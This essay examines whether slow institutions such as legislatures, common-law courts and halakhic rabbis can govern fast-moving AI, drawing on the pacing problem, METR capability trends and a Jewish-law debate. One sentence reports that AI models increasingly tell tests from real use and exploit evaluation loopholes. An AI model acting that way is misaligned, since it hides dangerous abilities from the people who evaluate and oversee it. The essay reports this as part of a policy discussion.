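# Can Slow, Deliberative Institutions Control Fast-Moving Technologies?

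## Slow institutions and the problem of pace

A slow institution is a body whose procedures take time by design. Legislatures, courts, churches and many other religious communities are examples. They decide through repeated votes, consensus, precedent or consultation, and their defenders consider the time well spent. AI companies, by contrast, release new models several times a year, and what the models can do may change noticeably between the first committee hearing on a bill and the day it becomes law. Scholars of law and technology asked long before AI whether slow institutions can control technologies that change much faster than they do, and what these institutions lose by waiting or by hurrying.

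### What the delay is for

Bills move slowly through the US Congress because the House and the Senate must pass the same text, and most bills need sixty of the Senate's hundred votes to end debate. Regulatory agencies usually publish a draft rule, take public comments, and answer the main points before the rule takes effect. Even after a law passes, its requirements may be delayed, as with the European Union's AI Act, which takes effect in stages. Courts wait until somebody brings a case, and then reason from precedent, the decisions of earlier courts in similar cases.

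Some slow institutions are religious. Halakhah is Jewish religious law, which rabbis have developed over many centuries from the Talmud and later rulings. The Ordnung is the largely unwritten set of rules an Amish congregation lives by, including rules on technology.

Defenders of slow procedures expect them to reduce errors, but extra review can block good bills as well as bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a legislative chamber passes 80% of the good bills it sees and 30% of the bad ones. If a second chamber judges independently and equally well, only 9% of bad bills get through both (0.3 × 0.3), but so do only 64% of good ones (0.8 × 0.8). Real chambers are less independent because parties coordinate across them, so a second chamber filters out fewer bills in practice. Whether it is worth having depends on which mistake does more harm, passing a bad bill or blocking a good one.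 Blocking a good bill is a modest loss if little changes while the legislature waits, but it may be a large one if a harm is growing in the meantime.

Slow deliberation is also expected to bring legitimacy, stability and compliance. People who lose a vote after a fair hearing have more reason to accept the result. Rules that seldom change let firms and families plan ahead, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists predictability for long-term investment among the benefits of regulation. People also tend to follow rules they helped make, which matters a good deal to a church or congregation because it has no police to enforce its rules.

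Slow procedures can also favor firms over consumers. Carvão and colleagues cite the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that firms with a lot at stake have stronger incentives to influence rule-making than consumers, who each have little at stake. Every extra hearing or comment period gives those firms another chance to influence the rules, so a longer procedure is not necessarily more careful.

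### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and co-authors set it out in 2011. The claim is that legal institutions fall behind because of how they work, however diligent the people in them are.

Institutions can fall behind a technology at several points. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper about robots that run on general AI models, separates three delays. Observational lag is the time before the authorities can see what is happening. Institutional lag is the time they then take to respond, and distributive lag is the time before help reaches the people who lost out. In Liu's example, mobile robots take over transport inside a warehouse while the workers go on picking, packing and checking. Nobody loses a job,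 so the employment statistics barely move, and a government that relies on them has no reason to act.

Liu also treats the lag as over only when a response changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, or delivers money or other material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. This is a useful standard for responsiveness, meaning how soon an institution acts after a technology or its harms appear. Slow procedure explains only the institutional part of the delay, since a legislature that could vote within a week would still be late if it took two years to find out what had changed.

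Speed alone would not let institutions control a technology, because of a problem David Collingridge described in 1980, known as the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early in its life, when nobody knows its effects. By the time its effects are known, people and businesses depend on it and it is expensive to change.

Social media is one example. Around 2005 a legislature could have set rules for children's accounts or the design of feeds with little disruption, because few people and few businesses relied on the platforms. But it would have been guessing, and might well have regulated the wrong thing. Two decades later, people use the platforms to keep up with friends, run shops and get news, and the same rules would disrupt all of this. There is also more evidence about the platforms' effects now, but people still disagree about them. As Carvão and colleagues describe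 the debate, advocates of precaution link light regulation of the platforms to a mental health crisis and democratic backsliding, while their opponents credit the hands-off internet policy of the 1990s with creating the modern online economy.

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but they may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Waiting also does not guarantee better evidence if tests are getting less reliable, a difficulty that Collingridge's version lacks. The report notes that models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

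### How fast AI is moving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times human experts on each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time the humans needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, which the model usually completes several times faster than a person.

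METR (2026) found that the time horizon of the leading models, meaning the length of task they can complete, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. Over a two-year Congress, the horizon would grow about 11-fold at the first rate and 64-fold at the second.

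Those multiples need careful interpretation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Researchers measuring these systems have also struggled to keep up. By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were getting harder to measure.

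Some evidence suggests that the pace itself is rising. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. This was higher than the earlier trend predicted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. A small team spent eleven weeks on the company's internal data, interviewed about fifteen employees, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is loose, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it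 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If the two used to contribute equally, and computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast for progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives these equal weight, output grows with the square root of labour, so three times the output takes nine times the labour.

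Cotra gives a range of four to nine for this step, then raises the figure to perhaps ten because the easy ideas are found first and later ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. If ten is right, researchers would do about five years' work, at the earlier pace, during a six-month public consultation. Cotra calls the number very uncertain, and it depends on a series of assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

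AI progress looks slower on ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks with AI companies' internal figures. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

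The kind of task explains much of the disagreement. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Where the work depends on judgement, institutions probably have more time than the headline numbers suggest. They have less where success is easy to check, as it is in breaking into a computer. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model whose files anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

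Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. In Liu's terms, this is observational lag, and faster voting would not shorten it.

### Two kinds of control, and what success would mean

Controlling the use of a technology means deciding who may use it, where and for what, as a school does when it keeps chatbots out of exams. Controlling development means deciding what companies build, how fast they build it and whether they release it. A family or a congregation can control use among its own members without outside permission. Controlling development requires authority over the companies, or over the chips and data centres they need, and few places have that authority. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United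 States and about 10% to China.

Rules on use do not govern a product's design. Carvão and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that a technology's architecture itself regulates behaviour, and a community that can only accept or refuse a product has no say in that architecture. Rules for the public also do not cover what a company does with models it has not released, and Anthropic's staff say such internal models have sped up their own work. If anyone will be able to download a model, its development has to be controlled before release, because nobody can recall the files once others have copied them.

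People who disagree about whether slow institutions are effective often have different kinds of success in mind. Preventing harm is the most demanding kind, because an institution has to act before the damage is done. Even then, success is hard to demonstrate, because a disaster that never happened leaves little evidence. Shaping how people use a technology is less demanding, because a rule that arrives ten years late may still change later use, even though it has failed everyone hurt in the meantime.

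A community may care most about keeping its values intact. An Amish congregation that restricts cars for this reason can succeed without slowing the car industry or stopping other people from driving. The remaining possible goal is to gain time. A year's delay is worth very little unless researchers, regulators or the public use it to learn or prepare.

An institution can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A congregation that keeps chatbots out of its homes and schools, for example, may preserve the life it wants, but its members can still be harmed if somebody uses an AI model to attack the local hospital's computers.

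## The view that slow, case-by-case law adapts well

Some defenders of old law think the pacing problem matters less than it seems. In their view, judges and rabbis who decide one case at a time can govern a technology without having foreseen it. Each ruling covers little beyond the facts of the dispute, so a bad one does limited damage and a later ruling can correct it. But when a legislature guesses wrong about a new technology, its law binds everyone until the legislature repeals it.

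### Halakhah as an evolving system

Moshe Koppel directs DICTA, a non-profit lab in Israel that builds AI tools for studying Jewish texts. In March 2024 he argued in the magazine Mosaic that traditional Judaism was well placed to cope with AI. Three writers responded, and Koppel explained his view of halakhah more fully in his reply, which Mosaic published in April.

He compares halakhah to biological evolution. Mutations are random, and the few that help a species reproduce become more common. Cultural innovations are deliberate, but people still cannot reliably tell in advance which ones will do harm. Halakhah falls between chance and planning because rabbis propose the innovations and observant communities do much of the selecting.

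When a new device raises a borderline question, rabbis answer only that question, and they often disagree. Communities follow different rulings, and over time most settle on the ones that work best. Students then learn the accepted rulings along with the arguments for the rejected ones, which trains their intuitions for the next borderline question.

Because of that last step, Koppel is wary of letting AI issue rulings. He expects AI to reliably answer questions that are simple enough to look up, such as which blessing to say over blueberries, and routine questions about kitchen accidents involving milk and meat. He thinks observant Jews will still take delicate personal matters and new problems to human authorities, with AI at most as a reference tool. People who get an answer without working through the arguments never develop the judgement to handle a new case, much as drivers who rely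 on a navigation app forget how to find their own way.

Rabbis do much of this work through responsa, which are written, reasoned answers to questions of halakhah. The rabbi states the question, collects the Talmudic cases and later rulings that resemble it, explains how earlier authorities told those cases apart, and decides where the new one belongs. Halakhah has no supreme court that could make the answer binding on all Jews, so other rabbis may adopt it, narrow it or ignore it. A rabbi can answer within days, but general acceptance may take decades.

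### Electricity on the Sabbath

The Mishnah, a code of rabbinic law from about 200 CE, lists 39 categories of labour forbidden on the Sabbath, including kindling a fire, building, writing and winnowing grain. When electric light reached homes, rabbis had to decide whether turning on a light fell into any of these categories.

They gave several answers. Some classed it as kindling, because the filament of an old-fashioned bulb glows with heat and medieval authorities had already discussed glowing metal. Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, a leading authority of the mid-twentieth century known as the Hazon Ish, compared closing a circuit to building, since it joins separate parts into a working whole. Yitzhak Schmelkes, writing in the nineteenth century, relied on a lesser, rabbinic ban on bringing something new into being, which the Talmud applies to perfuming cloth. Others classed it as putting the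 finishing touch to an object. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a Jerusalem authority of the next generation, found none of these arguments convincing for devices that produce neither light nor heat, but he upheld the ban because observant Jews had accepted it as custom.

The reason given for the ban determines both what it covers and how strict it is. The argument from kindling applies poorly to an LED, which has no glowing filament, while the argument from building would cover any circuit, including the one in a hearing aid. Only saving a life overrides a labour that the Torah itself forbids, but a rabbinic prohibition can give way to lesser needs, such as the comfort of a sick person.

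Even so, observant Jews agree on the result. Chaim Saiman, a legal scholar and one of Koppel's three respondents, writes in Mosaic that rabbis have argued for most of a century about which Talmudic model fits electricity, without reaching consensus. Sabbath observance has not suffered, he says, because nearly everyone in these communities believes that electrical devices, and more recently "tech" in general, would ruin the day.

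The agreement is harder to apply to newer devices, because they can turn themselves on. Koppel imagines a driverless car that has learned his habits and arrives on the Sabbath without his asking. If halakhah allowed everything of this kind, the Sabbath would become an ordinary day, but if it forbade every act that sets off a machine, observant Jews could not walk down a street full of sensors. Koppel expects rabbis to find a "sweet spot" between the two, and offers a 2013 ruling by Rabbi Asher Weiss as an example of how they look for it.

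Weiss had to answer two questions. The first was about switches that manufacturers design to get around the Sabbath laws. Touching such a switch removes an obstacle to a trigger that is already in place, so one could argue that the user causes the light to turn on only indirectly. The second was whether a Jew may walk through places where sensors will change a traffic signal or turn on a street lamp.

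The Talmud has two cases of indirect action that seem to conflict. It forbids winnowing, although the wind separates the grain from the chaff once somebody has thrown it into the air. But it allows people to place barrels of water in the path of a fire so that the heat bursts them and the water puts out the fire. Some commentators explain the difference by how people normally do each job. Winnowing always relies on the wind, so the indirect method is the forbidden one, whereas people usually put out fires directly. Others look at the result, which is immediate and certain with winnowing but delayed and uncertain with the barrels.

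Weiss followed the second line of reasoning. He prohibited the special switch because it turns on the light at once and without fail, and said a slight delay or a little uncertainty would make no difference. Sensors were harder, because walking past one also has an inevitable effect, and halakhah normally treats inevitable effects as if the person intended them. Weiss ruled that leniency is possible when the effect is both unintended and indirect. He considered it better to avoid the sensors but did not require people to stay off the street.

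Koppel thinks Weiss knew what was at stake, though the ruling reads as if the answer depended only on the texts. Even if Weiss chose the result first and found the reasons afterwards, as a sceptic might conclude, those reasons still limit how the ruling can be used. The leniency for sensors depends on a lack of intention, so it would not help somebody who walked past a sensor to light a dark path.

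### A 2019 ruling on autonomous machines

Rabbis have also applied this method to AI. *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019) is a responsum written for the Conservative movement, which accepts halakhah as binding but is more willing than Orthodoxy to revise it. The movement's law committee approved it 18 to 0 on June 19, 2019. Nevins asked whether Jews are responsible when a machine does forbidden work for them on the Sabbath, whether autonomous machines should make decisions about life and death, and whether a robot could perform a religious duty or count as a person.

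Nevins began his answer to the Sabbath question with the law of agency. A person's agent normally counts as that person, but there is an exception for wrongdoing. If I send someone to steal an ox, the thief is liable, because he should have refused. The rabbis of the Talmud asked what happens when the "agent" is a courtyard, which can acquire property for its owner when something lands in it. Ravina held that the exception applies only if the law binds the agent, and Rav Sama that it applies only if the agent is free to refuse. A courtyard fails both tests, so its owner remains responsible. Nevins put machines in the same position, since punishing a car for killing a pedestrian would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for stealing a goat.

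Halakhah also reduces responsibility for indirect effects, so what a machine does may not count fully as the user's own work. Nevins applied a distinction from the medieval commentator Nahmanides. A man ploughing with an animal controls it through the yoke, so the animal is like a tool in his hand, whereas a donkey carrying a load walks of its own accord, even if it pays some attention to its driver. Two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, had already compared driverless cars to the donkey when they wrote about liability for accidents. Nevins accepted that an autonomous machine is more than a tool, because it gathers information and works out for itself how to reach a goal. But the user still gives the command and gets the result at once, so Nevins assigned the user partial responsibility.

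Nevins found the closest existing practice in the rules about asking a non-Jew to work on the Sabbath. Rabbinic law generally forbids this but allows exceptions. He therefore ruled that a Jew should not ask a smart machine to do forbidden work on the Sabbath unless there is a reason such as illness, frailty, a threat to human dignity or the need to fulfil a commandment that day. A frail person could take a driverless car within the local limits of Sabbath travel. Typing the instructions would remain forbidden, because Nevins classes typing as a form of writing. People may arrange a machine's work before the Sabbath begins, provided the work does not spoil the character of the day.

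Nevins answered the other two questions more firmly. He held that humans must supervise AI systems and authorise any lethal action. A robot may fetch a prayer book, just as the Talmud lets an elephant or a monkey carry food for a Sabbath ritual if a responsible person receives it. But the robot cannot perform the religious duty itself. On personhood, he went back to Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi, who had decided that a golem, an artificial man from Jewish legend, could not be one of the ten people needed for communal prayer.

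The committee settled these questions more than three years before ChatGPT was released, which counts against the idea that old law is always late to deal with new technology. Part of the reasoning is now dated, however, because Nevins wrote that machines could not refuse orders within their operating limits, and chatbots now routinely refuse some requests. Rav Sama's test is therefore harder to apply than it was in 2019, while Ravina's still gives the same answer. Because the responsum sets out both tests, a later rabbi can see which part to reconsider.

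The responsum's authority is narrower than the unanimous vote suggests. Orthodox Jews do not follow the Conservative committee, and Nevins himself observes that communities rarely have anything like a police force to enforce halakhic rulings. He also wanted the laws of war to ban weapons that attack people without specific human permission, but no army has to obey a responsum, so he could only hope to persuade governments.

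### The common-law version

The secular argument dates back to at least 1790, when Edmund Burke, attacking the French revolutionaries, wrote that each person's stock of reason is small and that people do better to draw on what many generations have learned. He preferred slow reform because reformers can see the effect of one step before they take the next.

James Madison defended delay in the legislature. In Federalist 62 and 63, written in 1788 to support the proposed US Senate, he argued that a single large assembly easily gives way to sudden passions, and that a second chamber gives the public time to reconsider. He thought a senate might have saved the Athenians from condemning citizens to death one day and putting up statues to them the next. He also warned that constantly changing laws favour the few people with the money and information to keep up with them.

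The economist Friedrich Hayek added that the knowledge lawmakers would need is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns local circumstances nobody has written down. A central authority can never collect it all, so he favoured general rules that leave people free to use what they know.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) applies this tradition to AI. He argues that legislators should seldom write laws for particular technologies, because the common law, which courts build up case by case, already covers most of the harms. Judges hear both sides argue about events that have already happened, while legislators have to predict what will happen. Dickinson also shares Stigler's worry that large firms influence new rules.

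Dickinson tests the argument on defamation. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law can cover this statement even though no human wrote it, because the law has never required a human author. It requires only that the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault in doing so. Dickinson cites a 1983 case in Georgia over a telephone directory that misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same logic, an AI company would be liable if the falsehood came from a defective design, or if the company kept publishing it after being told about it.

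Driverless cars are more difficult. If a car swerves to avoid an obstacle that does not exist, nobody may be able to say whether the cause was the code, the training data or an unforeseeable interaction between systems, yet an injured person normally has to prove fault. Dickinson lists several solutions that courts already know. They can leave the loss to insurance, hold the manufacturer liable without proof of fault, or presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without it. The last doctrine helped plaintiffs who sued Toyota over cars that accelerated on their own. In 2013 a federal court let their cases go ahead although their expert could not identify the exact software fault.

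This flexibility comes from using standards instead of rules. "Do not exceed 70 miles per hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. A rule is easier to follow, but somebody has to work out its content in advance, and it goes out of date when circumstances change. A standard leaves the details to whoever decides the case later, so it can cover machines that its authors never imagined. However, people are less certain what a standard requires of them. Montana relied on a reasonableness standard for speeding from 1995 until 1998, when the state's supreme court struck it down as too vague.

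Dickinson's main historical example of bad technology law is the elevator. Passengers distrusted elevators at first. A New York department store installed one in 1857 but removed it because customers would not ride in it. Courts dealt with accidents by asking whether the owner had taken reasonable care, as they would with any other danger. Legislatures also passed detailed statutes, some of them odd. New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

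The elevator cases also contain evidence against him. Some of the statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors, which are sensible precautions, and he does not show that lawsuits alone would have made owners install them. In 1895 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with the company. New York's highest court dropped that requirement for negligently made products in 1916, and other states took decades to follow. The common law did adapt, but people injured in the meantime often had no claim against the manufacturer.

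Dickinson's account of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has a similar difficulty. Congress passed this anti-hacking law in 1986 and extended it ten years later to practically any computer on the internet. Its ban on exceeding "authorized access" then became broad enough to threaten employees who checked a social media account at work. Dickinson blames the drafting, with good reason. But judges working case by case were slow to repair the legislature's mistake. The lower courts disagreed about the meaning for years, and the Supreme Court did not settle on a narrow reading until 2021.

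He thinks companies should be free to innovate without prior permission, and the law should respond after somebody suffers a real injury. This works well when a model falsely accuses someone, because a court can award damages and the company can fix the model. It offers much less protection against a harm so large that no company could pay the damages.

### Saiman's reply

Saiman agrees with Koppel about the Sabbath but doubts that the rest of halakhah will adapt as smoothly. In Mosaic, he argues that legal trial and error works best when change comes in small steps, the community has time to adjust, and, most importantly, people broadly agree on what the rules are for. The Sabbath meets all three conditions. Rabbis have debated processes that run by themselves on the Sabbath for about two thousand years, since the schools of Hillel and Shammai, and everyone involved wants the day to remain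 different from the rest of the week.

He contrasts this with kosher food, particularly meat grown in a laboratory. When the technology was new, rabbis relied on a Talmudic principle that whatever comes from a thing shares its identity. Meat grown from pig cells would therefore be pork and could never be kosher. But if a company makes beef with DNA taken from cow's milk, the principle seems to make the beef a dairy product, which observant Jews could not eat with meat. If a laboratory wrote the DNA from scratch, there would be no animal source for the principle to apply to.

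Rabbis would then have to ask what the kosher laws are for, and they don't agree on the answer. One part of the Talmud deals mainly with ingredients, such as forbidden animals and mixtures of milk and meat. Another restricts food prepared by non-Jews, to discourage Jews from sharing meals with them. Over the centuries, rabbis in the Ashkenazi tradition of central and eastern Europe relaxed many of the social restrictions. A non-Jewish chef may cook kosher food, for example, as long as a Jew lights the oven. Meanwhile, the rules about ingredients and kitchen equipment became stricter, and they are now the main reason observant Jews eat separately.

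Laboratory food could undo this arrangement. If every ingredient became easy to make kosher, rabbis would have to say openly whether separation was part of the purpose. Signs of this problem have already appeared at the Orthodox Union, a large American certifier. It refused to certify Impossible Pork, although it contains only plants, yet it has certified imitation bacon bits for more than thirty years.

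Saiman expects different communities to want different answers. Israeli rabbis who care about national unity might welcome food that religious and secular Jews could eat together. American rabbis might fear losing a boundary that holds their communities together, and the kosher industry would have its own reasons to keep things as they are. Normally a consensus would form over generations, but if the new foods arrive within a few years, rival rulings may cause a lasting split before a consensus can form.

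Saiman made this forecast in 2024 and did not present it as a certainty. He was concerned about whether rulings would converge, not about how slowly rabbis rule, since the Conservative law committee had approved a responsum on cultured meat, also by Nevins, as early as November 2017. Rulings on electricity did converge, even without an agreed legal reason, because people already knew what kind of Sabbath they wanted. This suggests that the speed of a technology matters less when its users agree on what they are trying to protect. Defamation by chatbot fits the pattern, since hardly anyone defends false accusations of bribery. Courts will have less to build on where people disagree about whether something is a harm, as they may with AI companions.

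Koppel accepted much of the criticism. In his reply in Mosaic, he admitted he had assumed that intuitions about the Sabbath were clear enough for rabbis to steer the law towards a good outcome in advance. That made the Sabbath a possible exception to his own theory, in which nobody knows beforehand which rulings will prevail. He also agreed that similar clarity was unlikely in other areas, such as kosher food. He still held that halakhah evolves, and that it does so through concrete cases. Another respondent, David Zvi Kalman, wanted Jewish leaders to formulate basic moral attitudes first and derive rules from them later. Koppel answered that such attitudes have to grow out of the established rules.

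The whole exchange was about how AI would affect religious communities: their study, food, day of rest and sense of purpose. Koppel granted in his original Mosaic essay that a superintelligent AI might destroy humanity, but he did not want "the sci-fi nerds" to dominate the conversation. He later noted with approval that all three respondents also preferred to focus on other topics. None of them claimed that halakhah could control the development of AI.

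## The view that slow institutions come too late

A judge or rabbi who decides case by case has to wait for a case, and that wait may be too long. When the best chess programs still played like amateurs, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people may lose control of machines simply because people are slow. His *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that people will always control machines because people build them.

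Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. One of his examples was a checkers program that learned from its past games and could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did. But this could take years, and by then the machine would have finished and their criticism would change nothing. He compared them to a driver who sees a wall too late to brake.

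The power to stop a machine helps only if somebody knows when to use it. Wiener compared uninformed operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they cannot feel where their limbs are. He also imagined an automatic factory that makes as many bottles as possible. The owner discovers that production should have stopped six months earlier, and the unsold bottles bankrupt the business. The owner was free to shut the factory down, so the whole delay came from not knowing there was a problem, which Liu calls observational lag.

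Wiener also doubted that people could always learn from experience. He expected armies to use learning machines to launch nuclear weapons, and pointed out that nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars. Enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons would change too fast for the old lessons to apply. This is a problem for Dickinson's defence of the common law, because courts learn from accidents, and that works only if people survive the early accidents and later ones resemble them.

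Wiener wanted people's understanding of machines to keep pace with what the machines could do. Where people could not intervene in time, he thought they should be sure they had given the machine the purpose they really wanted. He rejected the "naive assumption" that using new powers sooner is always better.

His argument is mainly about people operating machines and applies only partly to legislatures and courts. Two years after a product's release, a court can still fine the company or order it to withdraw the product, although this helps little if the damage is permanent.

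### Kalman's case for acceleration

David Zvi Kalman, one of the writers who replied to Koppel in Mosaic, thinks religious leaders should hurry. He had already argued in the Jewish journal Sapir in 2023 that Judaism must offer moral guidance as fast as new moral problems appear, or it will become "morally obsolete".

Kalman starts from the idea that a moral tradition cannot choose its problems. If Judaism offers guidance on charity, abortion and immigration, it should also offer guidance on AI and genetic editing. Timing matters because people settle into habits. Once most of their friends and colleagues use a technology, refusing it is hard, and religious leaders who speak up then can only agree or disagree with norms that others have set. Kalman notes that social media had existed for almost twenty years before regulators gave it the attention it deserved.

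Kalman draws his historical evidence from how rabbis responded to the printing press and firearms, which both spread across Europe in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Rabbis took up the press within a few decades of its invention and used it to publish old and new books. They said little about firearms, although there were Jewish gunsmiths and arms dealers as early as the 1420s. Their occasional comments on guns came late and showed little interest in how destructive war was becoming. Kalman argues that the responses differed because printing affected the rabbis' own teaching and authority, while firearms did not change how Jewish communities worked.

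He sees the same narrow focus in later centuries. One of the first rabbis to discuss the Zeppelin asked only whether Jews could build a sukkah, the temporary hut used during an autumn festival, under one. When radio arrived, rabbis debated whether a cantor could lead prayers over the air.

Kalman's comparison is better evidence of inattention than of slowness. Rabbis could rule on guns as quickly as on books, but most did not think guns were their concern. Faster procedures would not have changed this. Prompt rulings probably would not have changed how wars were fought either, since European armies did not consult rabbis.

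Even with printing, rabbis were quicker to adopt the technology than to regulate it. Sapir's *Jewish Technophobia* describes their complaints about printing. Shmuel Eidels, a Talmudist of the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, noticed that readers who misunderstood a passage would "correct" it in the margin. A printer might then take the correction as authoritative and repeat the mistake in every copy. Rabbis in Salonika forbade Jews to print anything without the permission of six rabbis, but only in 1529, some thirty years after the city got its first press. When a book of responsa published in Venice in 1619 insulted a man from Mantua, his children persuaded the rabbinic authorities to have the page reprinted and replaced in existing copies.

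Printing flourished anyway, and many Jews were glad of it. David Ganz, a rabbi and historian who died in 1613, wrote that without printing the Torah would have been forgotten. *Jewish Technophobia* takes this history as a reason for calm about AI, though it allows that AI may be different. The history also suggests that a late rule can still correct some harms. The Mantua family got its remedy because the authorities could trace the copies of one book, which is much harder with something copied across the internet.

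*Jews Aren't Loud Enough about AI* (Kalman 2024), a reply to Koppel, raises a problem that faster rabbinic rulings would not solve. Governments, large companies and a few powerful individuals will make the most important decisions about AI, and they seldom ask rabbis for guidance. Rabbis also rule on the use of AI rather than its development. They may rule, for example, on whether a family can train a chatbot on a dead parent's writings, but they are likely to ignore whether companies should sell such chatbots at all. Kalman therefore wants Jewish leaders to make moral arguments that non-Jews can understand. Such arguments might give these leaders some influence over companies, but only as outsiders trying to persuade them.

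Kalman proposes a Jewish think tank that would work as fast as venture capitalists and technology companies. It would write ethical guidance for products that do not exist yet. This is one response to the Collingridge dilemma, though work on products that never appear would be wasted. The plan depends on foresight, which Koppel considers unreliable (*Will Jewish Tradition Adapt to AI?*, 2024). Kalman would also include venture capitalists in the discussions, which might make the guidance better informed but would give investors a chance to shape it in their own interest.

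Kalman concedes that "public morality can't be sped up". People develop moral intuitions through years of experience and conversation, and he thinks a thousand opinion pieces about AI in the classroom cannot replace a hundred teachers trying different policies. His solution is to let schools and congregations experiment. A school can restrict smartphones more easily than a government can, because children mind less if none of their classmates has one.

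Schools could introduce such rules within months, but it would still take years to learn which ones worked. A three-year trial of chatbots in schools would probably end with pupils using very different products from those they started with. Teachers might still learn something lasting, such as when pupils should attempt a problem without help, but they might learn less about any particular product.

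### The arithmetic of delay

The European Union's AI Act illustrates how much can change while a legislature works. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force roughly 40 months later, in August 2024. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about 52-fold in 40 months (2^(40/7)). At the more recent estimate of a doubling every four months, it would grow about 1,000-fold (2^10).

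Growth matters more for rules that depend on what models can do, such as a list of dangerous abilities that companies must test for. A duty to tell people they are talking to a machine applies to strong and weak models alike. The law was therefore not 52 times out of date when it took effect.

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, offers a way to think about how much delay is too much. Suppose x is the amount by which some harm exceeds an acceptable level. Left alone, it grows at a rate a. An institution pushes back in proportion to the harm it observes, with strength k, but its response takes effect only after a delay τ. The equation is:

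x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

Without a delay, the institution succeeds whenever k is larger than a. With a delay, a response only slightly stronger than the growth may be too weak, because it is based on an old and smaller value of x. A much stronger response keeps pushing x down after the harm has already fallen, so x overshoots and then swings back, further each time.

Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, show that no value of k works once τ reaches 1/a. Since the doubling time is about 0.69/a, the delay has to be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. That is roughly ten months if the harm doubles every seven months, and six months if it doubles every four. Their formula also gives the longest delay that a response of a particular strength can tolerate:

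| Strength of response (k ÷ a) | Delay limit, doubling every 7 months | Delay limit, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.5 months | 5.4 months |
| 2 | 6.1 months | 3.5 months |
| 5 | 2.8 months | 1.6 months |

At least in this model, a stronger response has to arrive sooner, so an institution that reacts late and harshly can make the swings worse.

The equation is only an illustration when applied to AI. Kunisch and Rodrigues study processes such as the diffusion of heat, not institutions. Legislatures do not adjust their response continuously, and a law can ban an activity outright. Nobody knows whether harm doubles whenever the length of tasks does. Harm might grow more slowly, or jump when models become able to do something new.

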